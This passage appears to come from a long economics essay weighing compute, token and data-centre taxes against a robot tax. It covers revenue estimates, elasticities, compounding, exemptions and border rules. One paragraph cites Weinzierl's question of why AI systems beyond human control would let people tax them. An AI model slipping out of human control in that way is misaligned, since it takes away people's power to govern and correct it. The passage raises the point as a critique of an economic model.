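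A tax on chip-hours or electricity would be easier to define than a robot tax in one respect, because it wouldn't depend on whether a machine took over somebody's job. A minimum size would exclude phones, laptops and cash machines. Congress could define a large data centre by its megawatts, much as it can define a heavy truck by its weight. An operator taxed on its metered electricity couldn't reduce its bill by relabelling the work.

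But a minimum size would let some companies avoid the tax, because a company can do a great deal of work on a small amount of its own hardware. The 40 chips in the example need only 50 kilowatts, a twentieth of the minimum in Salinas's bill. If a person can answer 50 queries a day for 250 days a year, those chips do the work of 8,000 people, and the company could run them in its basement without paying the tax. If Congress lowered the minimum to 50 kilowatts, it would also tax many universities and film studios.

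Ordinary cloud work is harder to deal with than laptops. The same chips can produce special effects for a film in the afternoon and run an AI customer-service chatbot at night. Congress could tax both uses, which would be simple but would reach far beyond AI. If it taxed only the AI work, officials would need reliable records of what each chip was doing. Senator Warner's bill would end expensing for data centres with at least 20% AI use, but operators could avoid that threshold by moving work around. An operator with five equal data centres would lose the tax break at one of them if it filled that one with AI. It could do almost as much AI work and keep the tax break at all five by spreading the work so that AI made up just under 20% of each.

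Exemptions would add to the difficulty. Albrecht expects requests to exempt medical AI, climate modelling and national security, and thinks each would attract lobbyists. Every exemption for a particular use would require officials to judge what the computing is for, and Summers doubted that the Internal Revenue Service could make that kind of judgement about robots.

A tax on all computing in large data centres is therefore much easier to define than a robot tax. The definition gets harder if Congress wants to tax only AI, and it is as hard as it was for robots if Congress wants to tax only the AI that replaces workers.

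## Is compute a better thing to tax than robots?

Compute is a better thing to tax than robots if the government mainly needs something it can measure. A compute tax would cover AI software as well as physical robots, and the government could collect it from a fairly small number of data-centre operators, many of whom already meter their chips to bill customers. Compute is a worse thing to tax if the government wants to charge employers for replacing people, because metering records an hour of chip time the same way whether it replaces a clerk or helps to find a drug.

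Suppose three companies each use 200,000 chip-hours a year. One answers 100 million customer queries, which would otherwise take 8,000 people. Another writes software that would otherwise take 100 programmers, since programming needs far more computing per job. The third searches for new antibiotics and replaces nobody.

| Use of 200,000 chip-hours | Jobs replaced | Compute tax at 60 cents per chip-hour | Compute tax per job | Payroll-tax equivalent at $7,650 per job |
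|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 8,000 | $120,000 | $15 | $61.2 million |
| Programming | 100 | $120,000 | $1,200 | $765,000 |
| Drug discovery | 0 | $120,000 | No jobs replaced | $0 |

*The figures are illustrative. The last column assumes that every worker earned $50,000.*

The compute tax treats the three companies alike, but a robot tax like the one Gates proposed in 2017 would charge them very different amounts.

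A compute tax can also send the money to the wrong country. A factory robot works in the same place as the workers it replaced, so the country that loses their wages can tax it. If a model in Virginia replaces a call centre in Nairobi, the United States collects the tax on data centres and Kenya gets nothing. Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax partly because governments can collect it where people use the AI.

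### Restrepo's objection and Johnson's defence

Albrecht quotes Pascual Restrepo's objection that a compute tax would also make useful work such as drug discovery more expensive. Restrepo also warned that heavy taxation could push AI development overseas, PYMNTS reports.

Restrepo doesn't oppose every tax on automation. The tax he considered with Acemoglu and Manera in 2020 would fall only on machines that do a job barely better than people do. A compute tax wouldn't single out those machines.

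Simon Johnson defends the tax because it would slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi's model implies that companies are automating too fast, and someone who agrees might accept some damage to other uses of compute in return for more time.

The damage from a compute tax depends on how much each user gains from computing. A 10% tax will hardly deter a drug company that spends $1 million on computing in the hope of a $10 million gain, but it may well lead a retailer to keep its staff if a chatbot would cost almost as much. A low tax therefore mostly stops uses that are barely profitable, which partly answers Restrepo. However, a weather laboratory with a fixed computing budget of $1 million would still get 9% less computing.

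### Korinek and Lockwood's first stage

Korinek and Lockwood treat the tax as a way to fund government if AI takes over most work. Korinek has ties to Anthropic, which such taxes would affect. He was already an unpaid adviser there when the paper came out, and in March 2026 he became one of the founding hires of the company's new research institute, according to Campus Technology's *New Anthropic Institute to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026). By September he was leading Anthropic's research on transformative AI, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). Anthropic sells AI to businesses, and the paper would exempt those sales from tax. However, the paper's proofs are public and rest on standard tax theory.

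In Stage 1 of their framework, AI does more and more of the work, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In Stage 2, AI systems also consume a growing share of it.

The problem in Stage 1 is that taxes on work bring in less as a share of the economy. If α is the share of income that goes to capital and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is

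(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε at 0.5, meaning that a 1% cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 0.5%, the formula gives these results:

| Labour's share of income | Tax rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 40% | 83% | 33% |
| 29% | 88% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |

All American taxes together raise about 25% of output. If labour's share of output fell below 29%, no tax on wages could raise that much. The rates in the table are far higher than any government would want to charge.

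That point is a long way off. Even if labour's share falls, wages and the taxes on them could still grow if AI makes the economy much larger. ITIF calculates that labour's share would have to drop by five percentage points in a single year before total tax revenue fell. Gordon and Patel describe a study by Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner in which AI reduces projected federal debt in every scenario, and reduces it most when workers lose their jobs and the gains go to the rich. Even in the harshest of those scenarios, AI displaces millions of workers rather than nearly all of them. Korinek and Lockwood's formula is more a warning about an extreme economy than a forecast for the next few budgets.

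Korinek and Lockwood mainly propose taxing consumption. A 25% tax on everything people buy works like a 20% tax on their wages and existing wealth. Someone with $100,000 in savings can buy $80,000 of goods, and the other $20,000 goes to the government, whether they spend it now or in 30 years. The owners of AI companies therefore pay the tax when they spend their gains, but it gives them no reason to invest less. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that a consumption tax would have to be about 37.5% to replace all current American taxes.

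This is why they would tax AI services that consumers buy and exempt those that businesses buy. A household would pay tax on a chatbot subscription or a robot cleaning service, but a factory would pay none on its robots or tokens. If the factory's savings lower its prices or raise its profits, somebody eventually spends the money, and the consumption tax applies then.

Korinek and Lockwood consider a compute tax self-defeating, like their example of a tax on steel, because it could slow the growth that pays for public spending. The comparison is fair in that many industries depend on computing, but it is less useful for judging who gains from the growth. Labour is by definition losing ground in Stage 1, so workers benefit only if the government taxes the gains and shares them.

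The United States may be a poor fit for this remedy, since it has no national value-added tax and federal consumption taxes raise little. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the best policy includes some tax on the normal return to capital if a government can't tax consumption enough, and they accept compute taxes as a secondary option in that case. Their opposition to a compute tax before Stage 2 therefore depends partly on whether Congress would pass a large consumption tax instead.

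The theory also gives little reason to single out chatbots now. One of the paper's lessons for today's economy is to tax most goods equally, so a household that pays 10% on its AI subscription should also pay 10% on its films. Different rates become more useful as labour's role shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments might then tax digital services more heavily because these services are easy to monitor.

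In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) point out that AI software needs chips to run on and robots to act through. Software is easy to copy and hardware isn't, so they expect hardware to become the bottleneck and its owners' share of income to rise towards 100%. They conclude that only policies aimed at this hardware can lastingly reduce inequality, and they prefer either giving everyone a share of it or taxing it to fund a basic income.

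If Growiec and colleagues are right about the bottleneck, compute would be a durable tax base. But they deliberately leave out how people decide what to save and how markets work, so their framework can't show how much investment a compute tax would prevent. Korinek and Lockwood's objection is about that lost investment.

### An economy run by AI

Consumption taxes fail in Stage 2 because AI systems consume very little that a government could tax. An AI company that keeps reinvesting its earnings in more data centres may never buy anything that a sales tax covers. It would pay few wages and might report little profit. Korinek and Lockwood think governments would then have to tax the capital itself, including chips and robots.

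They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own $100 trillion of capital that grows 20% a year before tax. A 4% tax on the resulting $120 trillion gives people $4.8 trillion and leaves $115.2 trillion to grow. A 20% tax gives them $24 trillion but leaves only $96 trillion, so the stock shrinks every year. By the tenth annual payment, the 4% tax brings in $17.2 trillion and the 20% tax brings in $16.6 trillion.

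The best rate depends on how patient people are. In the simplest version of the model, it equals the human discount rate, which is how much less people value something because it comes a year later. Economists often put that at around 4%. The rate applies to the whole stock of capital rather than to the income from it. In the example, the tax takes $4.8 trillion of a $20 trillion gain, or 24%.

The 4% figure depends on the assumptions. If people are less willing to postpone spending, they have a reason to take more from a fast-growing stock now, because there will be plenty later. With 20% growth and a common estimate of that willingness, Korinek and Lockwood's formula gives about 11%.

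Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Matthew Weinzierl (2025) of Harvard Business School asked why AI systems beyond human control would allow people to tax them. This is a serious problem for the second stage of the model, which gives AI systems control of all the capital but still assumes that a human government can collect whatever rate it chooses. Irwin and colleagues have a related worry about governments that no longer need their citizens' work. They compare such governments to oil states, which can neglect their people because the revenue comes from elsewhere, and they want AI taxes in place before that happens.

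Weinzierl thinks that if people do stay in charge, taxing capital would be less radical than Korinek and Lockwood suggest. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. In a very rich economy, some lost investment would matter little, and he argues that taxing the owners helps people accept the system as legitimate. The legitimacy argument could also support taxing capital well before Stage 2, but it favours taxing everyone who has profited from capital, not only the owners of chips.

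Weinzierl is more concerned about the people who lose their work in Stage 1. In the model, the only way to help them is an equal payment to everyone, and he doubts that this would be enough. He would rather subsidise work, including work that has personal meaning but little market value. With a 50% subsidy, a $10-an-hour job would pay $15. The final version of the paper cites research by Korinek and Juelfs that supports making aid conditional on work only if work has benefits that people overlook when they decide whether to take a job, such as social contact or daily structure, and Gates believes that it does.

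### Raising money or slowing automation

Korinek and Lockwood study taxes as a way to raise revenue, and explain in a footnote that they leave out the use of taxes to steer technology towards helping workers. Their framework therefore doesn't refute Johnson, who addresses a different question. Later in the paper, they summarise Korinek's work with Stiglitz on steering and note that "similar insights hold for compute or token taxes".

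Korinek's slides for a June 2026 talk at the Bank of England (Korinek 2026, *Transformative AI*) list raising revenue and discouraging harm as separate reasons for taxation. Under discouraging harm, they add "robot taxation?" in brackets.

A compute tax therefore protects wages best early on, because steering becomes less effective as wages shrink. It makes sense as a main source of revenue only much later, when taxes on work and consumption no longer raise enough money. Korinek and Lockwood's work doesn't support using it for that purpose in 2026.

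### Does a compute tax compound?

Albrecht makes the most thorough efficiency case against the tax. Computing is an input to almost everything, so Diamond and Mirrlees's argument against taxing inputs applies to it. He adds that such taxes compound. In his example, a 10% tariff on imported car parts becomes a 30% tax on the finished car, and he expects a compute tax to compound in the same way, though perhaps by less.

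Suppose a product costs $100 to make, including $20 of computing. A 10% compute tax adds $2, so the price rises by 2% if the company passes on the whole tax, or if it sets its price by adding a fixed percentage to its costs. If another $40 of the $100 goes to suppliers, and computing is a fifth of their costs too, the supplies cost 80 cents more and the total increase is 2.8%. Even if all the costs came from the company's or its suppliers' computing, the price couldn't rise by more than 10%, as long as the government taxed the same computing only once.

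The tax would compound if the government charged it at several points, such as 10% when a chipmaker sells chips, again when a data centre rents them out and again when an AI supplier sells the tokens.

| Sale | Price before this tax | Tax | Buyer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $8.00 | $0.80 | $8.80 |
| Chip-hours, after the data centre adds $4 | $12.80 | $1.28 | $14.08 |
| Tokens, after the AI supplier adds $8 | $22.08 | $2.21 | $24.29 |

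Without the taxes, the tokens would cost $20. The three taxes raise that cost by 21% and the price of the $100 product by 4.3%. To turn 10% into 30%, a government would have to tax the full value about three times, which could happen to a car part that crosses a border repeatedly.

Compounding is therefore a weak argument against a single tax at the data centre. It is a better argument against passing several of the bills now before Congress, since Wyden's tax on data centres and Casar's on AI companies could both fall on the same computing. The harm that Diamond and Mirrlees identified can occur without compounding. A company that faces a 10% tax on computing may choose a costlier method to avoid it, even if its customers would hardly have noticed a 2% price rise.

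Albrecht also argues that workers would end up paying the tax. If investors can move their money abroad, a tax on capital leaves less capital in the country, and workers with less equipment earn lower wages. This argument is sound for an engineer who uses AI to get more done, but not for someone who competes only with a machine. A tax that makes the machine more expensive lets that worker's wage rise, as in Korinek and Stiglitz's example of the $20 robot. The overall effect on wages depends on how many workers are in each position.

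### Would a subsidy be better?

Albrecht suggests that the best tax on compute might even be negative. Manufacturers learn to make chips more cheaply as they produce more of them, and cheaper computing helps inventors in other industries. If companies can't charge for these benefits, they will provide too little computing, and a subsidy could correct that. He makes this case cautiously, noting that Nvidia may already capture much of the benefit of its own experience and that people can claim side effects for almost anything.

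There may also be side effects in the other direction. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models companies whose customers include each other's workers. Suppose ten similar companies share a market, and one of them saves $20,000 by automating a job. The worker then spends $30,000 less. If that spending was spread evenly, the company loses $3,000 in sales and its rivals lose $27,000 between them. Each company therefore has a reason to automate, though all of them might be better off if they held back. With 100 companies, the company that automates would lose only $300 in sales, so more competition can make the problem worse.

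The argument holds only if new jobs, or spending by those who gain from automation, don't make up for the lost spending, and in a strong economy they may. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also recommend a tax on automation itself, set to match the harm to other companies. A compute tax would charge the antibiotic researchers for a fall in spending they did nothing to cause.

### Should governments tax capital at all?

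Albrecht also relies on a result by the economists Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd, who argued in the mid-1980s that governments shouldn't tax capital in the long run. At 5% a year, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. If a 20% tax reduces the return to 4%, the same $100 grows to $324, a quarter less. After 60 years the gap is 44%. Because of compound interest, a constant tax on returns takes a growing share of what people could buy further in the future, which gives them less reason to save for it.

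Albrecht writes that this applies "even in the short run". In Chamley's model, the government instead begins by taxing capital as heavily as the model permits, because owners can't undo investments they have already made. The tax drops to zero only later.

In 2020 Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning, who also co-wrote the paper on robots and Luddism, showed that even the long-run result doesn't follow from the original models. Judd divided people into workers and owners of capital. In that model, Straub and Werning found, the answer depends on how readily owners shift their spending from one year to another when returns change:

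- If they are reluctant to shift it (an elasticity below one), the best long-run tax is well above zero. Owners who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future spending.
- If they shift it readily (an elasticity above one), the best tax does fall to zero, but it may take centuries.

In Chamley's model, the best tax can stay at its upper limit forever, for example if the government starts with enough debt. Economists disagree about the elasticity, but Korinek and Lockwood themselves call a value below one the most realistic case.

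Korinek and Lockwood's argument against taxing capital holds up better than Albrecht's. It adapts Chamley and Judd's, but replaces the capital tax with a higher consumption tax, which also taxes people who are already rich. Straub and Werning studied governments without that option. Korinek and Lockwood's proof needs several other assumptions, including that nobody has trouble borrowing. Displaced workers often have trouble borrowing, and in Beraja and Zorzi's model this is the reason to slow automation.

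Straub and Werning's critique removes a blanket objection to taxing capital, but it doesn't make a case for taxing compute. They studied a tax on all capital, while a tax on chips but not on trucks or warehouses would also distort which equipment companies buy. Anyone persuaded by their results has more reason to support Gordon and Patel's proposal to tax capital income better in general than to support a compute tax.

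### What happens if businesses are exempt?

Exempting valuable uses to address Restrepo's objection has the same problem as Gates's plan to exempt purely beneficial uses. A drug-discovery programme would go untaxed even if it replaced laboratory technicians.

Exempting all business customers is much simpler, and a value-added tax already works in a similar way. Some customers would cheat. A freelancer could, for example, buy a chatbot subscription for work and use it to plan holidays, but tax authorities deal with the same problem for phones and cars.

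The exemption removes the tax from every company that automates a job. A retailer that replaces a customer service worker with a $50,000 AI subscription would pay no tax on it, so the tax would not affect its decision to automate. A student with a $20-a-month chatbot would pay $24 a year at a 10% rate. Albrecht similarly calls a token tax with this exemption an ordinary sales tax on AI services for consumers.

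Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a form of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from encouraging companies to choose AI over people. But they exempt chatbots that one business sells to another, so as not to discourage investment. They rate the risk to innovation as low for the token tax and high for a tax on computing operations. Much of that difference must come from the exemption, because a token tax that applied to businesses would discourage investment too.

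Exempting business use suits Korinek and Lockwood, who want to raise revenue and would collect it when people spend. But it defeats the purpose for Gates, Johnson and anyone else who wants to slow the replacement of workers. Taxing business use brings back Restrepo's objection, as well as the problem of identifying which businesses replace people if the tax is limited to them.

In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan proposes taxing the tokens that companies use, because companies pay social security contributions for workers but not for AI. The rate would start low and rise gradually as governments learned from experience. He also suggests a tax credit for companies that give workers additional training. The government could let companies use the credit only against the token tax. A company could claim a third of the credit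 for each year that the worker stayed employed, even with a different employer.

Suppose a company owes $30,000 a year in token tax and earns a $3,000 credit, spread over three years, for each of 20 workers it trains. If all of them stay employed, it can deduct $20,000 a year. If half lose their jobs immediately and don't find others, it can deduct only $10,000 a year. This restores part of the link between the tax and the worker. Officials could use payroll records alone to check who was still employed, without deciding whether AI had taken anyone's job. But they would have to decide what counts as additional training, and companies would be tempted to relabel the training they already provide. A company that never hired anyone would have nobody to train, so it would pay the full tax whether it was running an automated call centre or looking for new antibiotics.

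## How much could a compute tax raise, and how far would it slow automation?

At AI's current scale, a 3% tax would raise perhaps $9 billion to $17 billion a year and hardly slow automation. A 50% tax might raise about ten times as much, but AI spending would fall by a third or more. Every cut in AI use also shrinks what the government can tax. Gordon and Patel described this conflict between slowing automation and raising revenue in an August 2026 article that both the Tax Policy Center and Brookings published.

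### The conflict in numbers

Suppose suppliers pass the whole tax on to buyers, so a 3% tax raises the price of AI by 3%. Then

revenue = t × B × (1 + t)^(−e).

Here B is what buyers spent on AI before the tax, t is the tax rate, and e is how strongly buyers respond to the price. If e is 2, a 1% rise in price reduces use by about 2%.

If B is $100 billion, the tax is 50% and e is 2, buyers use 44% as much compute as before (1 divided by 1.5 squared). The tax then applies to $44 billion and raises $22 billion.

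| Tax rate | Revenue if e = 1 | Fall in use | Revenue if e = 2 | Fall in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $2.9 billion | 3% | $2.8 billion | 6% |
| 10% | $9.1 billion | 9% | $8.3 billion | 17% |
| 50% | $33.3 billion | 33% | $22.2 billion | 56% |
| 100% | $50.0 billion | 50% | $25.0 billion | 75% |

If e is 2, raising the tax rate from 50% to 100% brings in only $2.8 billion more and cuts the remaining use by over two fifths. Revenue falls if the rate goes above 100%. Whenever e is greater than 1, revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(e − 1), which is 50% if e is 3. If e is 1 or less, a higher rate always raises more. Reason Foundation compares a compute tax meant to slow AI with cigarette taxes, which raise a lot of money because many smokers keep smoking.

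The limited evidence suggests that e is around 1 in the short run. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many suppliers. When one supplier's price for a model was 1% higher, its sales of that model were a little over 1% lower. Those developers could buy the same model from another supplier, but switching would not avoid a tax on every supplier, so total use should fall by less. But the estimate is preliminary and reflects day-to-day price changes. Over several years, a company could rewrite its software to use fewer tokens or decide to keep its staff, so a value of 2 is also worth considering.

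Revenue can also fall without any drop in automation. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar ability. A company that switched from $50,000 of closed-model tokens to $5,000 of open-model tokens would pay a tenth of the tax and could automate just as much. Most developers haven't switched despite the 90% saving, and open models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens used on OpenRouter in December 2025. A 3% tax is unlikely to make them switch, but a 50% tax might.

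### Estimates for the United States

Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment in the United States at $581 billion this year. The better-known figure of almost $800 billion is for forecast spending by the hyperscalers, the largest American data-centre companies, and includes projects abroad and some work unrelated to AI.

AI revenue is harder to measure because companies often report it together with other sales. Goldman's strategists estimate that the five largest hyperscalers need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even on their investment, according to 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). That target is for the next few years and includes revenue from foreign customers, so a tax on sales to Americans would probably raise less at first than the table shows.

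| What the government taxes | 3% tax, e = 1 | 50% tax, e = 1 | 50% tax, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion of AI revenue | $8.7 billion | $100 billion | $67 billion |
| $581 billion of AI investment | $16.9 billion | $194 billion | $129 billion |

*The two rows shouldn't be added together, because AI companies need the revenue to pay for the investment.*

Even these tax bases may be optimistic, judging by a proposal in California. ThinkAdvisor's *Newsom Pitches Software Tax to Raise Billions in New Revenue* (2026) reports that a 7.25% sales tax on web-based software would raise $1.1 billion in the coming budget year. That implies only about $15 billion of taxable sales in a state with about a seventh of the American economy.

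The next table compares the tax on AI investment with payroll tax receipts, the federal deficit, and the cost of paying each American $100 a month. Ginn writes in *Don’t Tax Capital—Or Compute* that the deficit is about $1.9 trillion and that the Congressional Budget Office expects it to reach $3.1 trillion by 2036. The monthly payments would cost $408 billion a year for 340 million Americans.

| | Yearly amount | Share covered by a 3% tax (e = 1) | Share covered by a 50% tax (e = 2) |
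|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | $1.8 trillion | 0.9% | 7% |
| Federal deficit | $1.9 trillion | 0.9% | 7% |
| $100 a month for every American | $408 billion | 4% | 32% |

If e is 1, funding the $100 payments would take a tax of about 236% on AI investment, and investment would fall by 70%. If e is 2, no rate would raise enough. Albrecht likewise expects that a meaningful basic income would require "astronomical rates". He quotes Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise only "a little bit of money", which is clearly true of a tax in the low single digits.

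Michel goes further and argues that a 100% tax on next year's AI spending wouldn't cover the deficit, even if nobody spent less because of it. His base of $1.4 trillion is indeed smaller than the deficit, and it is a high estimate that favors the tax's supporters. It appears to be what hyperscalers would invest in 2027 in Goldman's most bullish scenario (Tan, 2026, *Goldman Sachs says the AI boom is bigger than investors think*). The bank's main forecast at the time was $1.1 trillion, and the consensus among analysts was $920 billion (龙, *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*). If American AI investment kept the same ratio to hyperscaler spending as in 2026, even the bullish scenario would give the United States only about $1 trillion to tax.

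But covering the whole deficit is a harsh test for any single tax. The corporate income tax raises $404 billion and fails it too.

The government would also lose some revenue from other taxes if AI grew more slowly. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030 under existing taxes. They warn that the gain could be smaller if income shifts from wages to lightly taxed capital. If a tax reduced AI use by 3% and the gain shrank in proportion, the government would lose about $6 billion, a large part of what a 3% tax would raise. Lautz and colleagues find a similar effect for Senator Warner's data-centre bill. Allowing for a slightly smaller economy lowers their ten-year revenue estimate from $29.9 billion to $18.2 billion.

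Gordon and Patel report that federal debt is on course to rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056, or to about 126% in the most favourable AI scenario they describe. A tax that raised $17 billion a year, about 0.05% of GDP, would lower the debt by roughly 1.6 percentage points of GDP over 30 years, if revenue kept pace with the economy and the interest rate on the debt matched the economy's growth rate. Gordon and Patel write that debt could instead fall below its current share of GDP if the government taxed the capital gains and profits from AI at ordinary rates.

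### Would the tax base grow if AI replaced workers?

Supporters can reply that these figures describe a young industry. The government will need the money only if AI replaces workers on a large scale, and in that case companies will spend far more on AI and the tax will raise more.

The tax base would grow with what companies pay for AI, not with the wages they stop paying. As AI gets cheaper, companies have more reason to replace people, but there is less spending to tax. Suppose AI replaces 10 million workers who earned $50,000 each and don't find other jobs. The government loses $11,470 in federal taxes on each job, or $115 billion in all. If AI does the work for half the wage, suppliers earn $250 billion and a 3% tax raises $7.5 billion. Replacing all the lost revenue would take a 46% tax. If AI does the work for a tenth of the wage, suppliers earn only $50 billion, and the tax would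 have to be 229%.

The existing corporate income tax, by contrast, would raise more as AI gets cheaper. An employer who replaces a worker with a $25,000 AI service saves $28,825 a year, including the employer's payroll tax. If all of that becomes taxable profit, the corporate tax on it is $6,053, or $61 billion for 10 million jobs. If the AI service costs $5,000, the total rises to $103 billion. Competition would turn some of the profit into lower prices, and some employers don't pay corporate tax, so the government would collect less than this, but probably still far more than it would from a 3% tax on AI.

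A smaller loss of work would also reduce tax revenue by more than a 3% compute tax would raise. The White House (2026) expects individual income taxes to bring in $2.6 trillion this year. A 1% fall in income and payroll tax receipts would cost the government about $44 billion.

Forecasts for the industry don't close the gap either. Goldman's analysts calculate that six hyperscalers would need about $470 billion of revenue a year from 2028 to 2030 to earn a 15% return on their 2026 and 2027 investments, according to 赵's *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？*. A 3% tax on that revenue would raise about $14 billion a year. Receipts from a tax on investment might stop growing, because construction can level off while AI use continues to rise. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending at $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then nearly flat until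 2030.

### How much automation would the tax prevent?

An employer will still automate a job if AI costs less than the worker even with the tax. A worker on $50,000 costs $53,825 with the employer's payroll tax. Suppose AI could do many such jobs at pre-tax costs spread evenly between almost nothing and $53,825. Without a tax, companies automate all of them. A 3% tax protects only 3% of the jobs, those for which AI would cost more than $52,257 before tax. A 50% tax protects a third, those for which AI would cost more than $35,883.

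In the same example, the 50% tax reduces the tax base, which is AI spending before tax, by 56%, as in the simple model with e at 2. It saves a third of the jobs that would otherwise have been automated. Spending falls by more than automation does because those jobs would have needed the most expensive AI.

Falling prices would soon undo much of this protection. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years. At that pace, a 50% tax would delay the point at which AI becomes cheaper than a given worker by about six weeks, and a 3% tax would delay it by three days. If prices only halved each year, the 50% tax would delay it by seven months and the 3% tax by two weeks. These estimates apply to jobs that existing models can do. Automating many other jobs would require a better model rather than a cheaper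 one, and a tax would delay that only if it slowed the development of new models. Gordon and Patel expect that a tax on the computing used in training would slow it.

This is a small gain from the tax for anyone who wants to give whole towns time to adjust, as Gates wanted to in 2017, but it fits his more modest claim in 2026 that a tax would slow the move away from human labour "a little".

### Which taxes would move abroad with the data centre?

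If an operator avoids a tax on chips, chip-hours, electricity or data-centre receipts by building in Canada, American companies can still use its AI to replace their staff. The government then loses the revenue, and the tax doesn't slow automation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives this as a reason to tax AI consumption, through tokens or sales, because customers are harder to move than data centres.

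It is hard to say how many data centres would leave, because much of the evidence consists of estimated tax bills rather than studies of where companies build. *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100* (Michel, 2026) uses a model by Jared Walczak of the Tax Foundation, in which a $1 billion data centre has $220 million in revenue and a 15% profit margin. Federal, state and local taxes take 24% of its profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, and 80% in Santa Clara County, California, a difference of over $18 million a year. Santa Clara is still one of the country's main data-centre markets, so some operators evidently think a good location is worth a much higher tax bill.

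A 3% federal tax on receipts would add $6.6 million to a data centre's tax bill. An operator could avoid it only by leaving the country, not by moving from California to North Carolina. If the operator left, American governments would also lose the taxes it already pays, about $7.9 million in Charlotte or $26.4 million in Santa Clara. Governments as a whole would lose money if the tax drove out more than 45% of data centres like the one in Charlotte, or more than 20% of those like the one in Santa Clara. Michel notes that most of the existing burden comes from property and electricity taxes, so the federal government could gain revenue while local governments lost it.

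ITIF warns that AI companies are already looking at Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates because of resistance to data centres in the United States. But since no federal compute tax exists, this doesn't show how companies would respond to one. Goldman estimates that the United States still attracts 58% of the world's AI investment. Better evidence may come from Virginia, where Faivre and Cen report that lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Researchers could compare construction there with construction in nearby states, although companies can move to another state more easily than to another country.

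### What border rules would a tax need?

Suppose an American supplier and a Canadian one each sell a $300 AI service that takes $100 of computing. A 10% American compute tax would cost the American supplier $10 and the Canadian one nothing. To treat them equally, Congress would have to charge $10 on the Canadian service when an American buys it, and refund $10 when the American supplier sells abroad. Officials would have to rely on the Canadian supplier's own records to know how much computing it had used. With a 3% tax on sales to American customers, both suppliers would owe $9, and officials would need to know only the price.

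Congress would still need a way to collect that tax from foreign suppliers. It could require large suppliers to register, and require American businesses to report and pay the tax on AI they buy from small ones. European countries use a similar rule for value-added tax on imported services. Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud company that runs the model collect and report the tax, but American officials would have less power over a cloud company abroad.

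Even a tax based on the customer's location would leave two gaps:

- Faivre and Cen worry that a tax on purchases would encourage companies to develop their own AI instead of buying it. They suggest adding a tax on data centres, or keeping the rate low enough that few companies would bother.
- A retailer could hire a call centre in the Philippines that uses AI. The invoice would be for customer support, so a tax on AI sales would miss it and might even encourage companies to move work abroad. A general tax on consumption would avoid this problem, since shoppers would pay the same tax on the shoes whoever answered their questions.

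### Who would bear the tax?

The simple revenue model assumes that buyers bear the whole tax, while Michel's example assumes that the data centre's operator does. He calculates that a 3% tax on receipts would bring the Santa Clara data centre's total tax bill to 100% of its profit, but only if the operator couldn't raise its prices at all. If it raised them by about 3% without losing customers, its profit would be unchanged.

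The result is probably somewhere in between. For a small tax, buyers bear a share of about s/(s + e), where s measures how strongly suppliers respond to the price they receive. In the short run, s is low because operators have already built their data centres and will keep running them as long as sales cover running costs. If s is 0.5 and e is 1, buyers bear a third of the tax, so a 3% tax raises prices by about 1% and slows automation only about a third as much as the simple model implies. Over several years, operators will build fewer data centres unless they can earn a normal return, so buyers bear more of the tax. If s rises to 5, they bear five sixths of it.

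Suppliers of open models may have to pass the tax on sooner. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 companies selling access to some of these models, and that much competition leaves little profit to absorb a tax. Owners of popular closed models probably have more profit to absorb it. But they may also find it hard to raise prices, because OpenAI and Anthropic were undercutting each other, as 龙 reported in June.

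Businesses would eventually pass much of the tax on to households through higher prices. If American households bore the entire $16.9 billion from a 3% tax on AI investment, it would cost each of them about $130 a year. Foreign customers of American data centres would bear some of that burden. A tax on sales to American customers would spare foreign buyers, so Americans would bear more of each dollar raised.
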